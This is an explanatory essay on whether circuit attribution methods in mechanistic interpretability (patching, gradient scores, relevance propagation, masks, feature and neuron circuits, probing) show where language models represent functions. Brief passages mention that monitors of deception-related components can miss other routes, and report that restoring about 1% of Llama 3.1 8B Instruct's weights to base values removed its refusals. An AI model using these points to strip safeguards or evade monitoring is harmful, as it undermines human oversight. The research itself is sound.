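# Do circuit attributions show where a model represents a function?

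## What it means to say that a function is in one part of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of its work on language models ends in a localisation claim, which is a claim that a specific part of a model performs or represents a specific function. For example, a paper might claim that one neuron recalls a fact, or that a few attention heads pick the right name. Researchers usually arrive at these claims by attribution, which means they score each part of the model by its contribution to a chosen output. They keep the small set of parts that score highest and call it a circuit.

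The usual claim, "the model does X here", can mean at least six different things, and whether the scores support it depends on which one is meant. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The books on the table", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers call this task subject-verb agreement.

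The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum, called the residual stream. At each token position, the sum starts as the embedding, and every layer adds vectors to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The margin, or logit difference, is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a margin of 0 means even odds and a margin of 3 means odds of about twenty to one in favor of "are".

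Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the stream vectors at those positions, passes it through a fixed linear map and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Information about "books" can therefore reach the position of "table", where the model has to predict the verb. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number to get the activations of the block's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector. The block scales each of these vectors by its neuron's activation and adds their sum to the stream.

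Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned from single neurons to learned features, which are usually directions in the space of activations that correspond to one concept each. A common way to find them is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. A feature may account for only part of a function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures that matter for refusal.

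Since everything enters the stream by addition, the final scores split into parts:

logits = (embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

Each component thus has its own direct share in the margin. (Transformers also rescale the stream, so this split holds only if one treats the scaling factor for the given input as fixed.) What a component adds to the stream stays in the sum, so any later component can take it as input. Researchers can therefore draw a transformer as a graph, with components as the nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that could take in its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 heads and MLP blocks in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. A circuit is a small part of such a graph.

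One well-known circuit uses two kinds of attention head. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, a head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of C records that B came before. At the second B, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, attends mostly to that position and copies C to the output. Barez and colleagues describe the two heads together as sufficient for this behaviour in this small model, but the induction head is not sufficient alone.

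### Six meanings of "the model does X here"

Suppose someone asks which part of a car brings it to a halt.

A component of a model *varies with* a function if its activation differs between inputs that call for the function and inputs that do not. A head whose output differs between "book" and "books" meets this standard, regardless of how later layers use that output. Similarly, a car's brake lights vary with braking because they come on whenever the driver brakes, and an observer can predict from them that the car is about to stop.

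A component of a model *contributes* to the output if changing the component's activation changes the output. In the same sense, a car's engine contributes to slowing the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator in gear. The engine drags on the wheels, so changing what it does changes how the car slows. Attribution scores measure or estimate a component's contribution by swapping activations between runs or by using gradients.

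The tyres are *necessary* because no brake can stop the car properly without them. A component of a model is necessary if the function fails when a researcher removes the component and leaves the rest of the model free to respond. Removing, or ablating, a component means overwriting its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input.

A component or circuit is *sufficient* for a function if it produces the function while the rest of the model is ablated. A car's handbrake is sufficient for braking, because it still stops the car with the brake pedal disconnected and the gearbox in neutral.

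A component is *specific* to a function if removing it harms that function clearly more than others. A car's brake pads are specific to stopping, because a car without them drives and steers as before. Removing the tyres would ruin steering and acceleration too, so they are not specific to stopping.

A stronger claim than any of these is that a part is the *only* one that could perform the function. This isn't true of the handbrake, because the foot brake can also stop the car. In a model, the claim means that no component or circuit without this part could produce the function. People who write about "the" circuit for a task imply this, often without meaning to.

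A component can vary with a function and contribute to it without being necessary, sufficient, specific to it, or the only candidate. The engine is such a component for stopping the car. Its load changes whenever the driver slows down, and it helps to slow the car. It is not necessary, because the car still stops on its brakes with the gearbox in neutral. It is also not sufficient, because a car slowed only by its engine keeps crawling at idling speed. It is not specific to stopping, because losing it would harm driving off far more, and it is not the only candidate, because other parts can stop the car. Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other either, as the tyres and the handbrake show.

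*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for refusal. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism.

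Barez and colleagues turn three of the six claims into scores. Each score uses a chosen output measure, M, averaged over chosen inputs. The figures below are invented examples for a model whose margin is 4 when intact.

| Score | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − (M with the component ablated ÷ M in the intact model) | The margin falls to 1, so the score is 0.75 |
| Sufficiency | M with everything else ablated ÷ M in the intact model | The margin is 1.2, so the score is 0.3 |
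| Specificity | Size of the effect on the target behaviour ÷ summed sizes of the effects on the target and the control behaviours | The ablation costs 3 on the target and 3 on each of three controls, so the score is 0.25 |

All three are matters of degree, and no theory specifies the value at which a component becomes "necessary". Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random sets of components of the same size. This addresses the objection that removing anything from a network does some harm, but it doesn't account for parts that every task needs. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a component that matters for producing fluent text at all will affect any measurement that depends on the text, and therefore asks for a comparison with components of the same layer, kind and general importance.

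Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. On most tasks, removing the task's circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set matched in size and type, which is evidence that the circuit is necessary. But removing other tasks' circuits reduced accuracy nearly as much. The average difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. This suggests that the circuits consist largely of components that several tasks need, rather than components specific to one task.

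### What different users need from a claim

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists purposes that such knowledge should serve, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour, modifying their internal mechanisms and predicting what they will do in new situations. These purposes require different claims about where a function is.

Someone who edits a model, for example to remove a harmful skill, needs the edited component to be necessary for the skill, because otherwise the rest of the model may still produce it. The component must also be specific to the skill, or the edit will damage other abilities. Monitoring a model often requires less. A component that merely varies with deception could serve as a warning, just as brake lights warn that a car is about to stop without causing it to stop. But the component has to vary with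 deception on the inputs the model receives in use, and monitoring it will miss any deception the model produces by a route that bypasses it.

Certification is perhaps the use with the most at stake, and it requires the claim that is hardest to support. To certify that a model can no longer do something because a component is gone, one has to know that nothing else in the model could do it. Barez and colleagues list proving that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs, among the tasks that most need mechanistic evidence, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also concede that a mechanistic analysis often finds one causal pathway but misses others.

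### Inputs, measure and unit

Each of the six claims needs to specify a set of inputs, an output measure and a unit. The handbrake is sufficient on a level road but perhaps not on an icy hill. It is sufficient if we measure whether the car stops, but may not be if we measure whether it stops within twenty metres. The unit matters too, because the brakes together may be necessary even when no single brake pad is. A checkable claim about a model would be that, on sentences of a given form, setting a particular head's output to zero lowers the margin of "are" over "is" by three quarters.

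The inputs matter because the measured effect is an average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such results as averages over a population of intervention tests, and a different population can give a different answer. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts built from several sentence templates and extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits in different groups. A circuit found on one group of sentences is therefore poor evidence about where the model computes agreement on the other. This does not prove that GPT-2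 small has two mechanisms for agreement, because different edges may still carry out the same computation.

Whether a component counts as necessary can depend on the measure. In the table, one ablation lowers the margin from 4 to 1, which gives the component a necessity of 0.75 by the margin. By accuracy, its necessity is zero if the margin stays positive on every prompt, because the model still prefers the right verb each time. The margin can also miss a component's effect. A component that raises the logits of "are" and "is" by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, even if the model would not predict a verb at all without it. Wu and colleagues name two other measures in use, the difference between the two probabilities and the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after an intervention. Either could detect this component's effect.

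Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, so the choice of unit is partly one of convenience, but it still affects the results. When Li and Subramani repeated their analysis on individual MLP neurons, of which their models have between 229,376 and 350,208, removing a task's own circuit damaged that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits had become specific to their tasks, but they were no longer stable across prompts. With one attribution method, the circuit shared across a task's prompts covered a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were neurons.

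Even when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, a researcher can test a circuit by keeping only the edges that the method selected or by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two tests in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a task in which the model has to copy a token from earlier in the sequence. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit's components can look sufficient for a task even when the selected edges alone are not.

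## How attribution scores are computed

Before computing attribution scores, a researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of paired inputs, an output measure and the units to score. For subject-verb agreement, the clean input could be "The books on the table" and the corrupted input "The book on the table", which has the same form but needs a different verb. The output measure is usually a margin, in this case that of "are" over "is". The units are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, or the edges between them.

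The choice of pairs limits what the scores can show, because a component that behaves the same way on both inputs scores zero, even if the model can't do the task without it. In this pair, any component that detects only that a verb should come next scores zero. A score therefore measures how much a component contributes to the difference in the model's output between the two inputs, which may be much less than it contributes to the task.

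### Patching in each direction

Activation patching is the most direct way to get a score. The researcher runs the model on both inputs and stores every activation. She then reruns the model on one input, replaces one component's activation with its stored value from the other input, recomputes all later components, and records how much the margin changes. She repeats this for every component and averages each component's results over many input pairs.

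Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) tests whether the model still predicts "are" when one component behaves as if there were only one book. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is enough to restore that prediction. Suppose the margin is 4 on the clean input and −4 on the corrupted one. If one head's clean activation raises the corrupted margin from −4 to 2, it restores 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, so the head's score is 0.75.

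*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes noising as a way to find the activations necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a way to find those sufficient to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate answers, labels its patching modes the same way. But "sufficient" is a weaker claim here than it is for the handbrake, which works with the other brakes disconnected. During denoising, the rest of the model is still processing an intact sentence about a book on a table, and it supplies everything the two inputs have in common. A high score therefore means that the component can carry over the difference between the inputs, not that it could produce agreement with everything else ablated.

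Patching in the two directions can also give different results for the same component, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains. If either of two heads can supply the noun's number, noising one changes nothing because the other still supplies it, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both heads, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss either redundant components or components that work only together.

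### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known circuit found by patching is for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. They built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the model's margin for the correct name over the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. For the corrupted inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice and no answer stood out.

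Ordinary patching lets a change spread through all later components, so a head may score highly only because another head uses its output. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate direct effects from indirect ones. They choose a head as the sender and either the final logits or an input to a later head as the receiver. They run the model on the clean sentence, but replace the sender's activation with the one from the corrupted sentence and hold every other head at its clean activation. The change can then reach the receiver only directly or through MLP blocks. They record the receiver's value in this run, then run the model on the clean sentence again, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one.

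Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads that raise the margin and two that lower it. They then looked for heads that influence where those three attend, then for heads that influence these in turn, until they reached heads that respond to the repeated name. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

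| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal with the help of the previous token heads |
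| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, take up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the name movers when a researcher removes them |

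Together the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The negative name movers work against this. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident in its answers, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The patching scores show which heads matter and by which route, but not what the heads do, so Wang and colleagues tested the heads' roles separately. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended only to a given name. For name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in activations from sentences that changed either the identity of the repeated name or its position. Both mattered, but position mattered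 more than twice as much. They also predicted that the model would do badly if both names occurred twice. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated John's name instead.

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the margin was about 3.1, 87% of the full model's. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position and include it only at the positions where it has a role. They left all the MLP blocks in place, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. The 87% therefore shows that the circuit's heads are sufficient without the other heads, given the MLP blocks' contribution.

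The account also has gaps. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for exceptions, they found sets for which the two margins differed by as much as 3.09.

This 2022 result became the usual test case for later methods, but researchers often change the corrupted sentence when they reuse the task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes only the second "John" to a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) swaps the two names, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The same head can get different scores in the two set-ups because each score measures the head's contribution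 to a different change in the model's output.

### Gradients in place of patching

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output, and larger models have far more. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation is the rate at which the margin changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass through the model gives this rate for every component, and the estimate is

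score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient at the clean input

When activations are vectors, the score is the dot product of the activation difference and the gradient. For an edge, the gradient is taken at the input of the receiving component, and the method is called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP takes one forward pass on each input and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

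The estimate is exact if the margin changes at a constant rate between the two activations, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the output is min(x, 1), which equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and the component's activation x is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at x = 3 is 0, so the score is 3 × 0 = 0, even though the component accounts for the whole output. This problem is called saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge in language models, gives it as the reason plain gradient scores often produce circuits that are missing key intermediate parts.

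Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov fix this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 while x is between 0 and 1 and 0 while x is between 1 and 3, so its average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. They call the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input tokens. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which takes little compute but gives a rough estimate. In the example, five evenly spaced steps would put x at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the score would be 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

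Averaging also makes it possible to use the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions as the output measure. That divergence is at its minimum at the clean input, so its gradient there is zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and true patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured how much of the model's performance survived when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the method missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG found that edge, and its circuits matched or beat EAP's on every task. But on IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's margin, while circuits from true patching quickly passed 80%. EAP-IG's scores correlated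 above 0.8 with the patching scores on all six tasks. Its ranking of all the edges was further from the patching ranking than plain EAP's was, and its advantage was in the few dozen edges that matter most.

Agreement with patching is also just one way to judge a gradient score. The table covers two components, a and b, that are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. It gives the score of a when either component alone is enough for the full output, and when both are needed.

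| Method | Either is enough: min(a + b, 1) | Both are needed: max(a + b − 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted into clean | 0 | 1 |
| Clean into corrupted | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean input | 0 | 1 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain gradient behaves like noising and also misses redundant components. The averaged gradient splits the credit among all the components involved, because they change together along the path. It therefore can't distinguish components that are redundant from components that are all needed together, so an EAP-IG score alone doesn't show whether a component is necessary.

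### Relevance patching

Averaging multiplies the number of backward passes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues avoid this with relevance patching (RelP), which keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining the decisions of classifiers. The coefficient comes from a backward pass with modified rules, which treats the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream as constants. The pass also treats a neuron's nonlinear function as the neuron's input times a multiplier fixed at its value on the clean input. Where the model multiplies two signals, the pass assigns half the credit to each.

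If we treat min(x, 1) this way, the fixed multiplier at x = 3 is 1/3, because the output is 1 = 3 × 1/3. With a corrupted activation of 0, the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct and takes only one backward pass. But with a corrupted activation of 1, the score is (3 − 1) × 1/3, or about 0.67, even though the output is 1 on both inputs and the true effect is therefore 0. The averaged gradient correctly gives 0.

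In practice, the rules often help a great deal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching scores with true patching scores on 100 pairs of IOI sentences in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was useless, with a correlation of 0.006 with true patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, possibly in part because RelP holds the attention weights constant. Its scores therefore leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend, and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers in this way.

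### From scores to a circuit

To turn the scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues choose edges by the absolute value of their scores. Keeping only edges with positive scores would produce a circuit that performs better, but it would leave out parts the model uses, such as the negative name movers.

Scoring each edge separately does not account for interactions between edges. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (2023) addresses this by removing edges one after another, starting with the whole graph and working from the output back to the input. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the predictions move from the full model's. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays out for the rest of the search. Each test therefore takes earlier removals into account, but the result depends on the threshold and the order. If either of two edges is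 enough to preserve the predictions, ACDC removes the one it reaches first and keeps the other, so the finished circuit shows only one of the two routes. ACDC also needs at least one run of the model per edge, which makes it slow on large models.

Learned masks allow a search over all components at once. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its own activation the model uses, and the corrupted activation makes up the rest. At 0.3, for example, the model uses 30% of the component's own activation and 70% of the corrupted one. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. The result depends on the strength of the penalty, training can be unstable, and a circuit of a different size usually requires a new mask.

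*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. At each training step, the method draws a circuit size k at random and shifts all the scores by the same amount until the resulting mask sums to k. Components with higher scores keep more of their own activation at every size, so training produces a single ranking that gives a circuit of any size. The method is related to the gradient scores, because a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training improves on that. At publication, the method led the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

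Training a mask to preserve an output measure selects components that can together produce the output when the rest of the model is corrupted. This is evidence that those components are sufficient, but the intact model may rely mainly on others, which the mask would not reveal. No ranking can fully describe how components interact. *Matryoshka Attribution* points out that a complete account would require intervening on every combination of components, which would take about 67 million runs per input for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone.

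### Features, neurons and parameters

To use any of these methods, a researcher must first decide what to score. Heads and MLP blocks are large units that may do many things, and since 2025 much attribution work has focused on smaller units.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that scores learned features using transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a small number of active features. As *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes, the researcher builds a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the MLP blocks, then freezes the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for one prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of the token embeddings and earlier features, so one backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier feature on it within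 that model. Repeating this for each feature and output token produces an attribution graph, which the researcher prunes and labels.

The effects are exact for the replacement model with its attention frozen, which differs from the original model. Transcoders reproduce MLP outputs imperfectly, so the graph contains error nodes for the difference. If much of the effect flows from these nodes, the graph may miss important mechanisms. Attribution graphs also often omit the features that determine where heads attend. On an IOI sentence, a graph could show a name arriving at the last position but not why the heads attended to that name. *circuit-tracer* therefore lets users change a feature's activation in the model and check whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

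Circuits of learned features had seemed much smaller than circuits of neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work was wrong to score the entries of an MLP block's output vector as neurons, instead of scoring the neurons' activations. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which favours using individual neurons for individual purposes, but nothing comparable favours using single entries of the output that way.

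Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of agreement sentence. They ranked units on 300 pairs of each kind and measured performance on 40 new pairs. Circuits of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output entries. When they also replaced averaged gradients with RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the margin, and removing them destroyed almost all of it. These circuits are as small as circuits of learned features, but they don't require training a second network and have no error nodes. The result applies to new sentences built on the same templates. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits differ a great deal from one prompt to the next. The two results are compatible because averaging over 300 pairs favours the neurons that many prompts share.

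Arora and colleagues also traced questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. For this question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Doing this changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states. On a set of 50 such questions, turning down one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. These interventions are better evidence than the scores are that the neurons do what their labels suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand because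 they were easy to interpret, leaving out 234 others with high scores. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, question whether activations are the right thing to divide up, because a model computes with its weights and features from a separate network are hard to relate to those weights. They split each weight matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Training favours subcomponents of which only a few are needed on any given input. It also includes an adversarial search for the combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose partial removal damages the output most. This guards against subcomponents that seem unneeded only because their effects cancel out when all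 of them are removed.

Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs between subcomponents for behaviours such as closing brackets and choosing "his" or "her". In attention layers, the subcomponents typically spanned several heads, even for a behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token. In the IOI circuit, heads 2.2 and 4.11 do this. If GPT-2 small spreads its computations in the same way, those two heads may be only the parts with the largest individual effects in a wider mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose GPT-2 small, and their own model is tiny by current standards, so their results are a reason for caution about treating heads as units but do not refute the circuit.

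Learned masks can also work on weights directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, with the base model Meta trained it from. They trained a mask to find the weight changes responsible for refusal, using another model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base-model values removed refusals while largely preserving the model's other abilities. The mask locates a small set of changes that refusal depends on, but the computation those changes affect may extend over many weights that training barely changed.

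## Carrying information and having it used

Researchers with attribution scores usually go on to describe what a component represents, such as the number of a noun or the position of a name. This description combines two claims. The first is that the component carries the information, meaning that its activation varies with the property. The second is that the model uses the information, meaning that later components respond to it in producing the behaviour. It is easy to show that a component carries information but much harder to show that the model uses it, and even an experiment that changes the model's answer may not be enough.

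### Functions and consumers

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function in the circulatory system because only the pumping helps explain how oxygen gets around the body. On this account, a part has a function only relative to the capacity we want to explain. For example, a car's brake lights have no function in stopping the car, but they have one in preventing collisions because the drivers behind respond to them.

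The same reasoning applies to a head whose output differs between singular and plural nouns. If no later component uses that output when the model produces a verb, the head has no function in subject-verb agreement, however well its output predicts the verb.

Some philosophers make this kind of response part of what it means to represent something. In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan argued that what a signal represents depends on its consumer, the system that responds to it. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers take cover. The splash represents danger, even if many splashes are false alarms, because taking cover helps the other beavers only if there is danger. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea requires that a component carry information about a property and that this information help explain how the system performs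 a task it has evolved or learned to do.

### Three conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like these into three conditions that researchers can test on a language model:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform a given task.
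- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding's example is BERT, a language model from Google that fills in missing words. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave". One hypothesis is that its activations represent whether each noun is singular or plural, and the grammatical structure that makes "man" the subject.

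To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, which is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts the property. The amount of information that the activation h carries about the property Z is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from knowing h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of the subjects are singular and half are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's average loss on new sentences can't be lower than H(Z | h), apart from sampling error. So if the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

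To test for use, the researcher changes the activation so that it carries less information about number but is otherwise the same. If BERT uses this information, "waves" and "wave" should become about equally likely. Reducing this information is difficult because nobody knows how BERT's later layers extract the number from the activation. Harding therefore requires the change to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. For example, one might count only linear probes that are no larger than necessary. It is also hard to leave everything else unchanged. If the change also damages the information about which noun is the subject, BERT may fail for that reason, which would not show that it used the number.

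When a model makes a mistake, misrepresentation may be the cause. Suppose BERT had chosen "wave" instead of "waves". If it misrepresented the subject's number, the activation should resemble those from sentences with plural subjects, and changing it to resemble the singular ones should make BERT choose "waves". If the activation already resembles the singular ones, the mistake must have another cause. On some accounts, a state can't carry false information, so carrying information doesn't allow for this kind of error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) attributes this view to the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true.

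Not everyone accepts all of this. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets conditions similar to those on information and use, but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves misrepresentation out, and objects that a general account of representation should not depend on a chosen task. That objection is reasonable for a general account, but it is less of a problem for localisation claims, which have to name a task anyway.

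### Probes and what the model uses

A successful probe is weak evidence for a localisation claim because activations carry so much information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing a sentence can't add information about the property, and no information is lost if different sentences produce different activations. A powerful enough probe could therefore find the property in the activations of a model that doesn't use it.

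In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's final activations, then used a projection to remove the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

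Removing any directions may damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
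| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes detected the start and end of phrases well, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered it by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, how well a probe predicted a property was almost uncorrelated with how much BERT's accuracy depended on it.

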